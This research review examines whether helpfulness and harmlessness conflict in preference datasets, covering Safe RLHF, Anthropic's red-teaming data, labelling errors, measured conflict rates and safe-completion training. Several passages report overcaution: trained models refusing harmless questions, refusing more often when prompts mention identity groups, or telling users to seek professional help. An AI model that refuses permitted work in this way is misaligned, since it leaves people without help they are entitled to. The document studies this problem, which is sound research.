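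Dai and colleagues train two models instead of fitting one reward model to both labels. The reward model, R, learns from the helpfulness labels through the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which pushes R(B) above R(A). The cost model, C, gives higher scores to more harmful answers, so the harmlessness label pushes C(B) above C(A). An extra term in its loss uses the safety marks to push C(B) above zero and C(A) below zero. Zero then serves as a fixed threshold between acceptable and unacceptable answers, which comparisons alone can't provide.

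Ideally, the chat model would maximise its average reward while keeping the cost of every answer at or below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every possible answer, so the team constrains the average instead:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0.

A larger d makes the limit stricter. The team used d = 0 in the first round of training and d = 3 in the next two, so the average cost then had to be −3 or lower. A weakness of limiting only the average is that very safe answers to some prompts can offset a harmful answer to another.

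To solve the constrained problem, Dai and colleagues use its Lagrangian form, where θ stands for the chat model's parameters:

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0 of −E[R] + λ(E[C] + d).

Here λ works as a price on harm. Training alternates between two steps. One improves the chat model at the current price, and the other raises the price if the average cost is over the limit or lowers it if the cost is under. At a given price, the refusal in the example beats the complying answer when

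λ > (R(B) − R(A)) / (C(B) − C(A)).

If B scores 3 points higher on reward and 6 points higher on cost, the refusal wins once λ exceeds 0.5. Since λ = (1 − w)/w, where w is the trade-off weight on helpfulness, a λ of 0.5 corresponds to a weight of two thirds. Safe RLHF therefore still uses a trade-off weight, but the developer chooses a limit on harm and training finds the weight that meets it.

### What Safe RLHF achieved

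The team applied three rounds of this method to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and the share of evaluation prompts that it answered harmfully fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model 364 Elo points above the original on helpfulness and 238 points above it on harmlessness, which correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons.

Helpfulness and harmlessness could both improve this much even if they conflict, because Alpaca-7B was weak on both. That left plenty of room to improve one without giving up any of the other, and a conflict forces a choice only after those improvements have been made.

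A comparison with fixed weights comes closer to testing whether helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. The Safe RLHF team trained models to maximise R − νC, where R scores helpfulness and C scores harmfulness, using seven values of ν from 0.01 to 100. Values of 5 and above, or 0.5 and below, improved one trait but worsened the other. Values of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as Safe RLHF, according to GPT-4's judgements.

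Separate labels also seemed to make the annotators' work easier. They agreed with one another on 69.00% of helpfulness labels and 66.53% of safety labels, but on only 61.65% of overall preferences. We'd expect this if choosing an overall preference requires people to weigh two values and they weigh them differently. However, narrower questions usually get more consistent answers whether or not the values conflict. In early discussions, the team found that annotators could have trouble understanding "artificially decoupled" criteria, and wrote guides to explain the distinction.

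Dai and colleagues conclude that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in most scenarios. Their prompts came largely from safety datasets and red-teaming, so they can't support a claim that broad.

A later test found a problem that the original results don't show. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) used Safe RLHF to train the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The model refused 21% of 817 harmless factual questions, compared with about 7% for two methods based on DPO. A good answer to these questions is both helpful and harmless, so a conflict between the two values can't justify the refusals. The training algorithm seems to matter a great deal. Liang and colleagues' own method trains a separate model for each trait and adds the resulting weight changes to one base model. With the same preference dataset, this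 method had a refusal rate of 10% when they used DPO and 70% when they used reinforcement learning.

### What the need for two models proves

Meta also trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that the tension between these goals can make it hard for one model to do well on both, since it would have to tell adversarial prompts from safe ones as well as pick the better answer. Separate models make the task easier, which is a practical reason to use them, but Anthropic's largest reward model did both jobs.

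Meta's helpfulness and safety models did about equally well on Meta's safety comparisons, getting 62.8% and 64.5% right. The gap was wider on helpfulness comparisons, where the helpfulness model got 63.2% right and the safety model 56.2%. Neither model fell below chance, but each was trained partly on the other's kind of data, so these results don't contradict Anthropic's finding for models trained on only one kind.

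Mathematically, a chat model doesn't need two scores to behave well. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, proved that once we know the right λ, the constrained problem reduces to ordinary training on a single reward, r + λg, where r is the helpfulness score and g is the safety score. The best chat model then gives each answer a probability proportional to

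π_ref × exp((r + λg)/β),

where π_ref and β are the starting model's probability and the strength of the drift penalty, as in DPO. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) adds that training for helpfulness and then for safety leads to the same optimum as training for both together. It also warns against simply fixing λ in advance, which isn't always a valid way to solve the constrained problem. Having two models lets developers search for the right λ and change it later without collecting new labels. They could do all of this with data that contained no conflict pairs, so the use of two models isn't evidence of a conflict.

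What happens as λ changes is better evidence. Differentiating the formula above shows that a small increase in λ changes average helpfulness at a rate of

Cov(r, g) / β,

where the covariance is between the helpfulness and safety scores of the model's own answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. If safer answers tend to be more helpful, putting more weight on safety makes the model more helpful too. Helpfulness falls only if the covariance is negative.

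Huang and colleagues trained versions of Alpaca-7B with different values of λ, using about 27,000 dual-labelled pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Versions with a larger λ tended to give safer but less helpful answers. This pattern held both when the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF scored the answers and when GPT-4 did.

That can happen even if most pairs in the training data are agreement pairs. Training makes answers that are both unhelpful and harmful rare, and those answers produce the easiest agreement pairs. Among the remaining answers, gaining on one trait more often means losing on the other. The trade-off curve therefore reflects the choices a trained model faces on safety-related prompts much more than how often the labels in its training data disagreed.

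## The view that the conflict comes from collection methods and labelling error

Some researchers think the apparent conflict comes mostly from the data rather than from helpfulness and harmlessness themselves. One explanation is that Anthropic's way of collecting comparisons made a bare refusal look like the ideal harmless answer, although better answers exist. Another is that many labels are wrong, which can create the appearance of a conflict where there is none. Either could be true without the other, because accurate labels wouldn't make up for a lack of good refusals, and a well-designed dataset can still be labelled carelessly.

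### What red-teaming taught Anthropic's models

Having red-teamers pick the more harmful reply loses very little information in a single pair, because Anthropic could reverse the label. But each conversation continued from the chosen reply, so red-teaming conversations got worse as they went on, while helpfulness conversations got better. After the first turn, red-teamers were usually choosing between replies from an assistant that had already started to misbehave. Bai and colleagues concluded that models could learn from this data what to avoid, but not what a sophisticated response to a harmful request would look like.

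The wording of the question also matters when both replies are safe. Suppose one reply is "I can't answer that" and the other explains the risks and suggests somewhere to get help. A worker asked to pick the more harmful reply has little reason to choose either, but a worker asked to pick the better reply would probably choose the explanation. Since Anthropic discarded the pairs with the weakest preferences, many comparisons like this may be missing from the training set.

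A flat refusal therefore scored about as well as any response could, and it was easy to learn because a model only has to recognise that a request is harmful. This helps explain why some early models were so overcautious that they told users to seek therapy or professional help whenever they expressed any displeasure. During training, the chat model's harmlessness scores from the reward model rose to the top of the range found in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores remained in the ordinary range. The team thought they had trained too hard on harmlessness and not hard enough on helpfulness. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning partly fixed the problem.

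They also had a more ambitious remedy in mind, a "hostage negotiator" model that would explain why a request is harmful and perhaps try to talk the person out of it. To train one, they planned to have workers choose the best possible response to a harmful request. This isn't trivial. In an early version of the experiment, workers who were trying to provoke bad behaviour sometimes got confused when they also had to pick the least harmful reply, and they often recorded the wrong choice.

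### Which replies won in the harmlessness data

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, checked what kind of reply the harmlessness labels had rewarded. They read about 4,200 of the winning conversations in Anthropic's red-teaming data, a random tenth of the total, and sorted them into three groups:

| Winning reply | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: declines for safety reasons, or explains the harm and gives advice | 11.8% |
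| Unhelpful: nonsense, a repeated question, a failure to understand | 44.5% |
| Harmful: complies or expresses a harmful opinion, but less badly than the alternative | 43.7% |

The researchers sorted the conversations themselves and read each one only once, so the exact shares are uncertain. But even if the true share of good examples were twice what they counted, fewer than a quarter of the preferred responses would show how to handle a harmful request well. Some of the prompts also weren't harmful. For example, one worker tried to red-team the model by asking what it would write if it were eating alphabet soup.

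These results suggest another explanation for the reversal in Bai and colleagues' mixture experiment. If the preferred reply is often garbled and the rejected one is a competent answer to a bad request, a model trained to reward competent help will choose the rejected reply. The reversal would then be partly due to the 2022 models being bad at refusing.

Chehbouni and colleagues also used DPO to train three small, older models on the data, choosing models with little prior safety training. After training on the helpfulness data alone, the models refused about 0.1% of safe test prompts and at most 1.4% of unsafe ones. After training on the full dataset, they refused 16–34% of safe prompts and 44–63% of unsafe ones. The test counts any reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, including apologies for not understanding the question. The models could easily have learned to apologise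 this way from unhelpful replies that were labelled as preferred.

Training on the full dataset also seems to have made the models associate some groups of people with harm. The GPT-2 version refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans, compared with 30% of those that mentioned young people. When the researchers removed training pairs whose prompts contained any of 50 identity terms, the GPT-2 version's refusal rate on safe prompts fell from 34% to 23%. A second model improved less, and the third didn't improve.

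When a model refuses a harmless question because it mentions an ethnic group, the refusal is both less helpful and more harmful than an answer, so the model isn't trading one goal for the other. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite Anthropic's study and found that half mentioned a trade-off, which the literature tended to treat as an unavoidable consequence of making models safe. They attribute much of the trade-off to oversimplified objectives and poor data, but concede that the two principles can really conflict, for instance when someone asks for step-by-step instructions for killing a person.

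### Replacing the flat refusal

Later in 2022, Anthropic tried to avoid flat refusals with Constitutional AI. In this method, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a short list of written principles, and a model replaces crowdworkers in choosing the less harmful of two answers. Anthropic said it wanted an assistant that engages with harmful requests by explaining its objections, and reported that the result was harmless without being evasive. The method directly addresses the shortage of good refusals because it changes the available answers as well as the labeller.

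Other developers have moved in the same direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research on training models to give explanations and safer alternatives when they decline. The most detailed results come from OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method used to train GPT-5.

Earlier OpenAI models learned either to comply in full or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan and colleagues show that this approach was brittle. They asked the reasoning model o3 for the same details of a pyrotechnic firing circuit in two ways, and it answered the version that read like an engineering problem but refused the one that sounded more like a plan. GPT-5 withheld the figures even when given the engineering version, but pointed to the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for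 buying certified equipment.

In safe-completion training, a reward model gives each answer a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

r = h × s.

A response that clearly violates the policy has s = 0 and scores zero, however helpful it is. A flat refusal is safe but has a low h, so it also scores low. To score well on a dangerous request, the model has to say something useful that stays within the policy.

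The team used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users to compare two models that differed only in their safety training. A model graded the answers. The safe-completion model was safer on ambiguous requests and about equally safe on the rest, except that it was slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with illicit acts. Its safe answers to malicious requests were also more helpful, by over one point on a four-point scale.

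Human reviewers then compared the models on 2,000 prompts:

| Comparison | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-completion model vs. refusal-trained model | 90% vs. 87% | 53% vs. 30% |
| GPT-5 vs. o3 | 90% vs. 85% | 56% vs. 32% |

The remaining failures were also less severe. On prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

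The grading rules inflate the model-graded gain in helpfulness. They give a hard refusal the lowest score and allow a refusal with concrete alternatives to score 3 out of 4, so switching from one to the other raises the score almost by definition. The human comparison is better evidence because reviewers chose the more helpful answer for themselves. It shows that o3 and the refusal-trained model were sacrificing helpfulness unnecessarily.

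Multiplying the scores doesn't remove the trade-off weight, however, because the two scoring scales now determine how much safety to give up for helpfulness. Suppose a detailed answer to a borderline request has h = 0.9 and s = 0.6, while a cautious overview has h = 0.5 and s = 1. The detailed answer earns 0.54 and the overview 0.50, so training favours the riskier answer. If the safety scorer had been slightly stricter and given the detailed answer 0.5, that answer would have earned 0.45, and training would have favoured the overview.

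### Requests that still leave a conflict

Yuan and colleagues also score helpfulness more broadly, including "indirect" help, which supports the user's underlying goals and well-being when the model can't do what the user asked. A thoughtful refusal can therefore be very helpful. In most of the data discussed so far, helpfulness means doing what the user asked, so a thoughtful refusal is still less helpful than working instructions.

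Better answers therefore remove some conflict pairs and leave others. On a request for dangerous instructions, and with the narrower definition of helpfulness, the usual pairings work out like this:

| The two answers | More helpful | Less harmful | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal, explained refusal | Explained refusal | Explained refusal, or a tie | No |
| Flat refusal, safe overview | Safe overview | A tie, or slightly the refusal | Rarely |
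| Explained refusal, full instructions | Full instructions | Explained refusal | Yes |
| Safe overview, full instructions | Full instructions | Safe overview | Yes |

Even the best possible answer may leave a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, depending on what the person needs. If a car owner asks how thieves operate, OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of common methods, which may be all the owner wanted. But a licensed pyrotechnician who asks for firing-circuit figures has a legitimate use for them, and a checklist is a poor substitute. The same figures make the answer useful and dangerous, so no rewrite can remove the danger and still meet the need.

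When a user states a harmful purpose, such as blowing up a building, the policy requires the model to decline even if it would normally provide the information. This deliberately gives up direct helpfulness, so the conflict remains even if nearly everyone agrees with the decision.

### How many labels are wrong

People make labelling mistakes even when they have better answers to choose from. Anthropic's researchers labelled about 320 test pairs themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63% of them, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Bai and colleagues call this agreement poor compared with similar projects, though they suspect that the sample was unusually hard. The predictions of their largest reward model, which was trained on the workers' labels, matched the researchers' labels slightly more often than the workers' own labels did.

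If every pair has a right answer and both groups err independently at the same rate e, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.63, which gives e ≈ 0.25.

So each group would be wrong about a quarter of the time. If the researchers were always right, the workers would be wrong 37% of the time.

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, looked for individual errors in the 160,800 training pairs of Anthropic's public dataset. For each pair, they found the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts and measured how much showing a language model each of these as an example changed its confidence in the recorded label. They flagged the 8,500 pairs with the most extreme results and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare each one with the neighbour that contradicted it most. Gemini confirmed a contradiction in 41% of these comparisons and attributed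 it to the flagged pair itself 32.4% of the time, compared with 14.9% for randomly chosen pairs.

Some of the labelling errors are hard to dispute. In one pair from the test set, a user who has been drinking asks about driving home. One reply suggests a test drive to see if it's safe, the other suggests a bus or a taxi, and the label favours the test drive. We'd expect labels like this if red-teamers sometimes lost track of which reply to pick, though other mistakes could produce them too.

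The 14.9% figure is an uncertain estimate of the overall error rate. Gemini was the only judge for the training data, and it found errors in 19.7% of a smaller random sample of pairs. On the test set, where the team also used models from Meta and Anthropic, each pair of judges agreed on 60–68% of comparisons. Gemini confirmed 191 errors in the test set, but all three judges confirmed only 38.

The judges also had instructions to put harmlessness above helpfulness, while workers in the helpfulness task did not. If a worker correctly picked the more helpful answer and it was also the riskier one, a judge following those instructions would call the label wrong. The audit may therefore count some real conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness as labelling errors.

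Relabelling by written rules has a similar weakness. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), a set of rules reversed 65 of 465 safety labels, or 14%. The rules depend on a language model's description of each prompt. When a different model supplied the descriptions, 46 of the 465 new labels flipped and ten more were lost because no rule applied.

### Disagreement that isn't error

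The calculation from the 63% figure assumes that each pair has a right answer, but many pairs may not. When Zhang and colleagues sorted disagreements between annotators by cause, they found errors in the responses, such as made-up facts, in only 14% of cases in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Unclear requests played a part in 20% and 22%, and formatting in 20% and 32%. A disagreement could have several causes. They attribute most disagreements to individual taste. In MultiPref, 20% of the disagreements involved two different ways of refusing, so "choose the best refusal" wouldn't have an obvious answer either.

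People also want different things from AI. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 people's written instructions for how an AI model should behave. Safety guardrails were among the most divisive features, with some people asking for them and others rejecting them as censorship. Two such people could agree on which answer is more helpful and which is more harmful, and still disagree about which is better overall. Treating one of them as mistaken would hide a real difference in how they weigh helpfulness against harmlessness.

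A third possibility is that the labeller has no real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels are answers people made up on the spot, as often happens in opinion surveys. They cite one person who rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another person rated the harm of two requests to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems at 100 and 0, although the requests were essentially the same. Across prompts that differed only in wording, 16.7% of ratings by the same person differed by more than 30 points.

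Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges reflected no preference. They selected those 44 because they were inconsistent, so the result doesn't show how common such ratings are. The ratings were also numerical scores, which are harder to give consistently than a choice between two answers. A label that reflects no preference affects a measured conflict rate much as a random label would.

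### What errors do to a conflict rate

Suppose one answer in every pair is better on both traits, and the helpfulness and harmlessness labels are each wrong 10% of the time, independently. A false conflict appears whenever exactly one label is wrong. Each label has a 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% chance of being the only wrong one, so 18% of the pairs look like conflicts even though none of them are. In another 1% of pairs, both labels are wrong and agree on the worse answer, so no conflict appears.

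More generally, if each label is wrong with probability e, the chance that exactly one is wrong is q = 2e(1 − e). A true conflict pair still looks like one unless exactly one label is wrong, so with a true conflict rate c,

measured rate = c(1 − q) + (1 − c)q = q + (1 − 2q)c.

| Error rate of each label | Measured rate if the true rate is 0% | If it is 10% | If it is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 17.6% | 58.1% |
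| 10% | 18.0% | 24.4% | 56.4% |
| 15% | 25.5% | 30.4% | 54.9% |
| 25% | 37.5% | 40.0% | 52.5% |

Errors like these matter most when the true conflict rate is low. With 10% errors, the 19.2% conflict rate between helpfulness and truthfulness in UltraFeedback would correspond to a true rate of about 2%, and the 53.8% rate between helpfulness and harmlessness in BeaverTails to about 56%. Independent errors can't move a rate from one side of 50% to the other. Random errors also can't explain the reversal in Anthropic's reward models, because noise alone would leave their accuracy at 50%.

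Two people judging the same trait with error rate e also disagree with probability q, so repeat labels can be used to estimate q roughly. The Safe RLHF annotators disagreed on roughly a third of the labels for each trait. If all of that disagreement were independent error, about 32% of pairs with no true conflict would look like conflicts. This estimate is probably too high, because Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that much disagreement comes from differences in taste.

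Assuming that errors are independent also puts the estimated rate of false conflicts near its maximum. If each label is wrong 10% of the time, the rate is 20% minus twice the chance that both are wrong. That gives 18% if the errors are independent, 20% if they never coincide, and zero if they always do. Some errors probably do coincide, for instance when a fluent answer leads the rater to overrate it on both traits.

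Other biases cancel out when raters compare two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, but a rater who is equally lenient towards both answers will still rank them in the same order. The leniency would matter much more for labels that mark a single answer as safe or unsafe.

### Scoring every trait at once

When a rater scores several traits in one sitting, the scores can also agree too often. People who like an answer overall tend to rate it higher on everything, which psychologists call the halo effect. If a rater judges helpfulness correctly but copies that verdict to harmlessness on a fraction k of pairs, and makes no other errors, the measured conflict rate is (1 − k)c, where c is the true rate. For example, if 30% of pairs are true conflicts and the rater copies the verdict half the time, the measured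 rate is 15%.

A halo effect could have influenced the figures in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), in which clinicians chose between two answers to medical questions and also rated the answers for harmlessness. In 5,162 votes, the preferred answer had a higher harmlessness rating than the other answer 54.0% of the time, the same rating about 42% of the time, and a lower rating 4.0% of the time. Excluding ties, preference and harmlessness ratings conflicted in about 7% of votes. Clinicians may have rated the answer they preferred as safer because they liked it. They may also have put safety first, or safe medical answers may tend to be better in other ways.

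The Safe RLHF labels could have the same problem. But the annotators' guides stressed the distinction between the two traits, which might have led some annotators to look for differences that weren't there. Having different people label each trait would prevent one person's overall impression from shaping both labels. The two sets of errors would then be closer to independent, and researchers could use repeat labels on a sample of pairs to estimate q and correct the conflict rate for it.

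## How large a share of comparisons set one good trait against another

Published conflict rates range from about 3% to 77%, depending on the traits, the prompts, the labeller and whether more or less of a trait counts as good. The figures below come from two studies. Li and colleagues counted conflicts in BeaverTails and in HelpSteer, a general-purpose dataset in which people scored answers on five traits. Tsoi and Dönmez counted them in HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

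| Dataset | Traits | Labeller | How the study counted conflicts | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Helpfulness, harmlessness | People | Li and colleagues: the two labels differ | 53.8% |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, correctness | People | Tsoi and Dönmez: the two labels differ, ties dropped | 2.7% |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, coherence | People | Same | 6.7% |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, complexity | People | Same | 20.2% |
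| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, verbosity (longer counts as better) | People | Same | 22.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Helpfulness, instruction-following | GPT-4 | Same | 16.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Helpfulness, honesty | GPT-4 | Same | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Helpfulness, truthfulness | GPT-4 | Same | 19.2% |
| HelpSteer | Three traits | People | Li and colleagues: any two labels differ | 11.9% |
| HelpSteer | Four traits | People | Same | 15.9% |
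| HelpSteer | Five traits | People | Same | 17.9% |

The BeaverTails row is the only one that involves harmlessness and the only one above 50%, the rate we'd expect from two unrelated labels. But BeaverTails also differs from the other datasets in that its prompts are safety-related questions. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback have no harmlessness labels, so we can't tell from these figures whether helpfulness and harmlessness would conflict as often on ordinary requests.

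The share of BeaverTails pairs in which helpfulness and harmlessness conflict is above 50%, and the excess is probably not due to chance. Li and colleagues used a subset called BeaverTails-10K, and if it has about 10,000 pairs, the standard error is about half a percentage point. Still, one answer was both more helpful and less harmful in 46% of pairs, even though the questions concern safety.

### How annotators label one pair twice

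The same group at Peking University built BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, and in both datasets annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. *PKU-SafeRLHF* reports that language models wrote 77.6% of that dataset's prompts. The team gave these models definitions of various kinds of harm, example questions and safety guidelines, and asked for new questions that would violate the guidelines.

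The team generated the answers with small Llama models it had fine-tuned only to follow instructions. For each prompt, it took one answer, generated ten more, and paired the first with one of the three least similar to it. Pairing dissimilar answers probably produces more pairs in which one answer refuses and the other complies, and so more conflicts, than random pairing would.

As in Safe RLHF, annotators first marked each answer for safety, then ranked the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, with the safety marks visible. They used 19 categories of harm instead of 14, and also graded the severity of any harm. GPT-4 suggested labels with reasons, and the annotators made the final judgement. GPT-4 also checked 20% of the labelled data, and people checked a sample of the batches that passed. BeaverTails had relied on human annotators, with a quality-control team rechecking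 about 10% of their work. GPT-4 and the PKU-SafeRLHF crowdworkers agreed 82.3% of the time, but this may overstate the reliability of the labels, since annotators could see GPT-4's suggestions.

The written guidelines probably affect the conflict rate too. Annotators judge helpfulness first by accuracy, then by how informative and concise an answer is and how well it follows instructions. If someone asks how to hurt people with sulfuric acid, a refusal that explains the danger and how to treat a burn counts as more helpful than "Sorry, I can't help you." The team also warns annotators that safety often conflicts with the other qualities, especially when the request is dangerous. Their example is bomb-making instructions, which become less safe as they become more accurate and complete. Annotators who have read this warning may be quicker to see a conflict.

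In one of the paper's two labelled examples, someone whose company faces a government lawsuit asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One answer suggests using an intermediary, and the other says bribery is illegal and recommends a lawyer. The annotators ranked the second answer higher for both helpfulness and harmlessness, although only the first did what the user asked. So even a clearly criminal request can produce an agreement pair when annotators give credit for useful advice.

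In the other example, a conflict pair, someone asks how to steal classified information from a government database. Both answers describe phishing attacks and are unsafe, but one ranked higher for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check 43,452 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and found a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one in only 16.0%, so conflicts between two unsafe answers may be common.

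Nobody seems to have published a conflict rate for PKU-SafeRLHF, although anyone could calculate one from the released labels. The closest figure may be the 53.8% for BeaverTails. Tsoi and Dönmez use the PKU-SafeRLHF-10K subset and cite the BeaverTails paper as one of its sources, so that subset may overlap with, or even be the same as, the BeaverTails-10K subset that Li and colleagues used. The full PKU-SafeRLHF dataset has newer prompts, answers and labels, so its rate could be quite different.

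One experiment suggests less conflict. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), researchers trained a language model to maximise a helpfulness reward, with no penalty for harm. Its answers beat the starting model's on helpfulness 72.5% of the time and on harmlessness 60.7%. The researchers conclude that the two traits are positively correlated in language models. If more helpful answers tended to be more harmful, we'd expect this training to have made the model less safe.

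However, if the starting model was weak on both traits, it could have improved on both even if they conflict, as Alpaca-7B could under Safe RLHF. And if labelers count a well-explained refusal as helpful, as in the bribery example, a reward for helpfulness also partly rewards harmlessness.

### Conflicts with other traits

In HelpSteer, helpfulness rarely conflicts with correctness or coherence, partly because of how these traits are defined. Li and colleagues describe correctness as factual precision and relevance, and an irrelevant answer can hardly be helpful. Complexity and verbosity each conflict with helpfulness about a fifth of the time, but neither is obviously a good trait.

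The verbosity rate becomes 77.4% if shorter answers count as better, because without ties, reversing the preference swaps all agreements and conflicts. The complexity rate would likewise rise from 20.2% to 79.8% if simpler answers counted as better. Both reversed rates are much higher than the rate for harmlessness in BeaverTails.

There is a decent case for counting brevity as a good trait, since the PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines treat it as part of helpfulness when two answers contain the same information. So someone could use the same answers and annotators to show that good traits usually agree, by choosing correctness, or that they usually conflict, by choosing brevity.

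UltraFeedback is more relevant to the optimistic argument because it rates honesty and truthfulness, which are values in the ordinary sense. Its conflict rates of 16–19% are far above the 2.7% for correctness in HelpSteer. Some of the difference may be real, since an answer that admits ignorance can be truthful without being much help but probably wouldn't score well for correctness. The labeller's mistakes may also contribute, as independent errors in a tenth of the labels could account for most of these conflicts. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) describes UltraFeedback's objectives as compatible because training a model on one tended to help with another.

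Tsoi and Dönmez also measured how closely the traits go together in a model's own answers. They had a model answer 400 new prompts, used a reward model called ArmoRM to score every answer on both traits, and calculated the correlation between the scores. We can compare this with the correlation implied by the conflict rate, using the earlier formula r = cos(π × conflict rate):

| Trait compared with helpfulness | Conflict rate | Correlation implied by the rate | Correlation in a model's answers |
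|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (HelpSteer) | 2.7% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Coherence (HelpSteer) | 6.7% | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Complexity (HelpSteer) | 20.2% | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| Verbosity (HelpSteer) | 22.6% | 0.76 | −0.16 |
| Instruction-following (UltraFeedback) | 16.4% | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Honesty (UltraFeedback) | 18.1% | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Truthfulness (UltraFeedback) | 19.2% | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The two correlations are close for every trait except complexity and verbosity. They can differ because a conflict rate compares two answers to the same prompt, while the other measure compares answers to different prompts. When people see two answers to one question, they usually find the longer one more helpful. Across different questions, a long answer may only mean that the question was complicated or the model rambled. The close match for UltraFeedback may be partly luck, since Tsoi and Dönmez found that length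 and repetition distorted ArmoRM's scores for models trained on that dataset.

### Counting several traits at once

The conflict rate in HelpSteer rises from 11.9% with three traits to 17.9% with five, because each added trait can conflict with the others. Unrelated labels would conflict in 75% of pairs with three traits and in about 94% with five, so the HelpSteer traits agree much more often than unrelated labels would.

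However, the reported five-trait rate of 17.9% doesn't fit with the HelpSteer rates for individual traits. Verbosity alone conflicts with helpfulness in 22.6% of pairs, and each of those pairs has a conflict among the five traits. If both studies had counted the same pairs in the same way, the five-trait rate would therefore be at least 22.6%.

Ties are a likely reason. If 20 of 100 pairs have equal verbosity scores and 18 of the other 80 are conflict pairs, the conflict rate is 22.5% with the ties excluded and 18% with them included. Requiring a clear winner on all five traits could also lower the rate by leaving only the pairs in which one answer is much better than the other. Choices like these can change a conflict rate by several percentage points even when the labels stay the same.

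### Re-scoring UltraFeedback for safety

Many developers train on a version of UltraFeedback that combines GPT-4's scores for the four traits to label one answer in each pair "chosen" and the other "rejected". *Helpful or Safe?* tests whether these labels favour helpfulness over safety. The researchers rescored 500 random pairs with reward models. Two general-purpose models, Skywork-Reward-V2-8B and ArmoRM-8B, scored the chosen answer higher in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs. ArmoRM also has a separate safety score, learned from BeaverTails, which was higher for the chosen answer in only 45.2% of pairs. The researchers say these results are consistent with the labels encoding a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety.

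But the safety scorer may have been unsuited to the task. It was trained on questions about subjects such as crime and violence, which gives it little basis for choosing between two explanations of a spreadsheet formula. It agreed with the verdict on 226 of the 500 pairs (45%), whereas choosing at random would produce about 250 agreements. The 95% confidence interval for its agreement rate runs from about 41% to just under 50%, so the result is barely distinguishable from chance.

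A rough calculation helps to show what a real preference for helpfulness over safety would require. Suppose that a fraction s of the pairs raise a genuine safety issue and that on those pairs the verdict agrees with the safety scorer a fraction a of the time. On all the others, the scorer guesses. Then

agreement = 0.5 × (1 − s) + a × s.

If the verdict went against safety every time a safety issue arose (a = 0), 9.6% of pairs would have to raise one to bring agreement down to 45.2%. If the verdict went against safety 53.8% of the time, as the helpfulness label does in BeaverTails, agreement would be 46.2% even if every pair raised a safety issue. A value choice could therefore explain the whole result only if UltraFeedback contained many dangerous requests and the verdicts on them nearly always went against safety. A smaller effect combined with sampling error is more plausible. If 5% of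 pairs raised a safety issue and the verdicts on them always went against safety, expected agreement would be 47.5%, about one standard error above the observed figure.

A scorer used outside its domain can also do worse than guessing. If it learned from BeaverTails that short or evasive answers are safer, it would tend to reject the fuller answers that people and GPT-4 often prefer. We could distinguish between these explanations by separating dangerous prompts from ordinary ones. If the verdicts favour helpfulness over safety, the disagreement should be concentrated in the dangerous prompts, whereas a bias towards short answers should affect ordinary prompts too.

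In UltraFeedback, the general-purpose scorers disagreed with the verdict in about a quarter of pairs, while GPT-4's own scores for helpfulness and truthfulness conflicted in less than a fifth. Changing the grader therefore seems to change the preferred answer more often than changing the trait does.

### How often people choose the less safe answer

The clinicians in *Preferred, Not Safer* rated answers on three other criteria related to safety as well as on harmlessness. Across 5,168 comparisons, they seldom preferred the answer that they rated as worse on any one of the four:

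| Criterion | Preferred answer rated higher | Rated the same | Rated lower | Conflict rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 6.9% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% | 6.8% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% | 3.3% |

These conflicts are between one trait and an overall preference, which may already give weight to safety, so we can't compare their rate directly with the conflict rate in BeaverTails.

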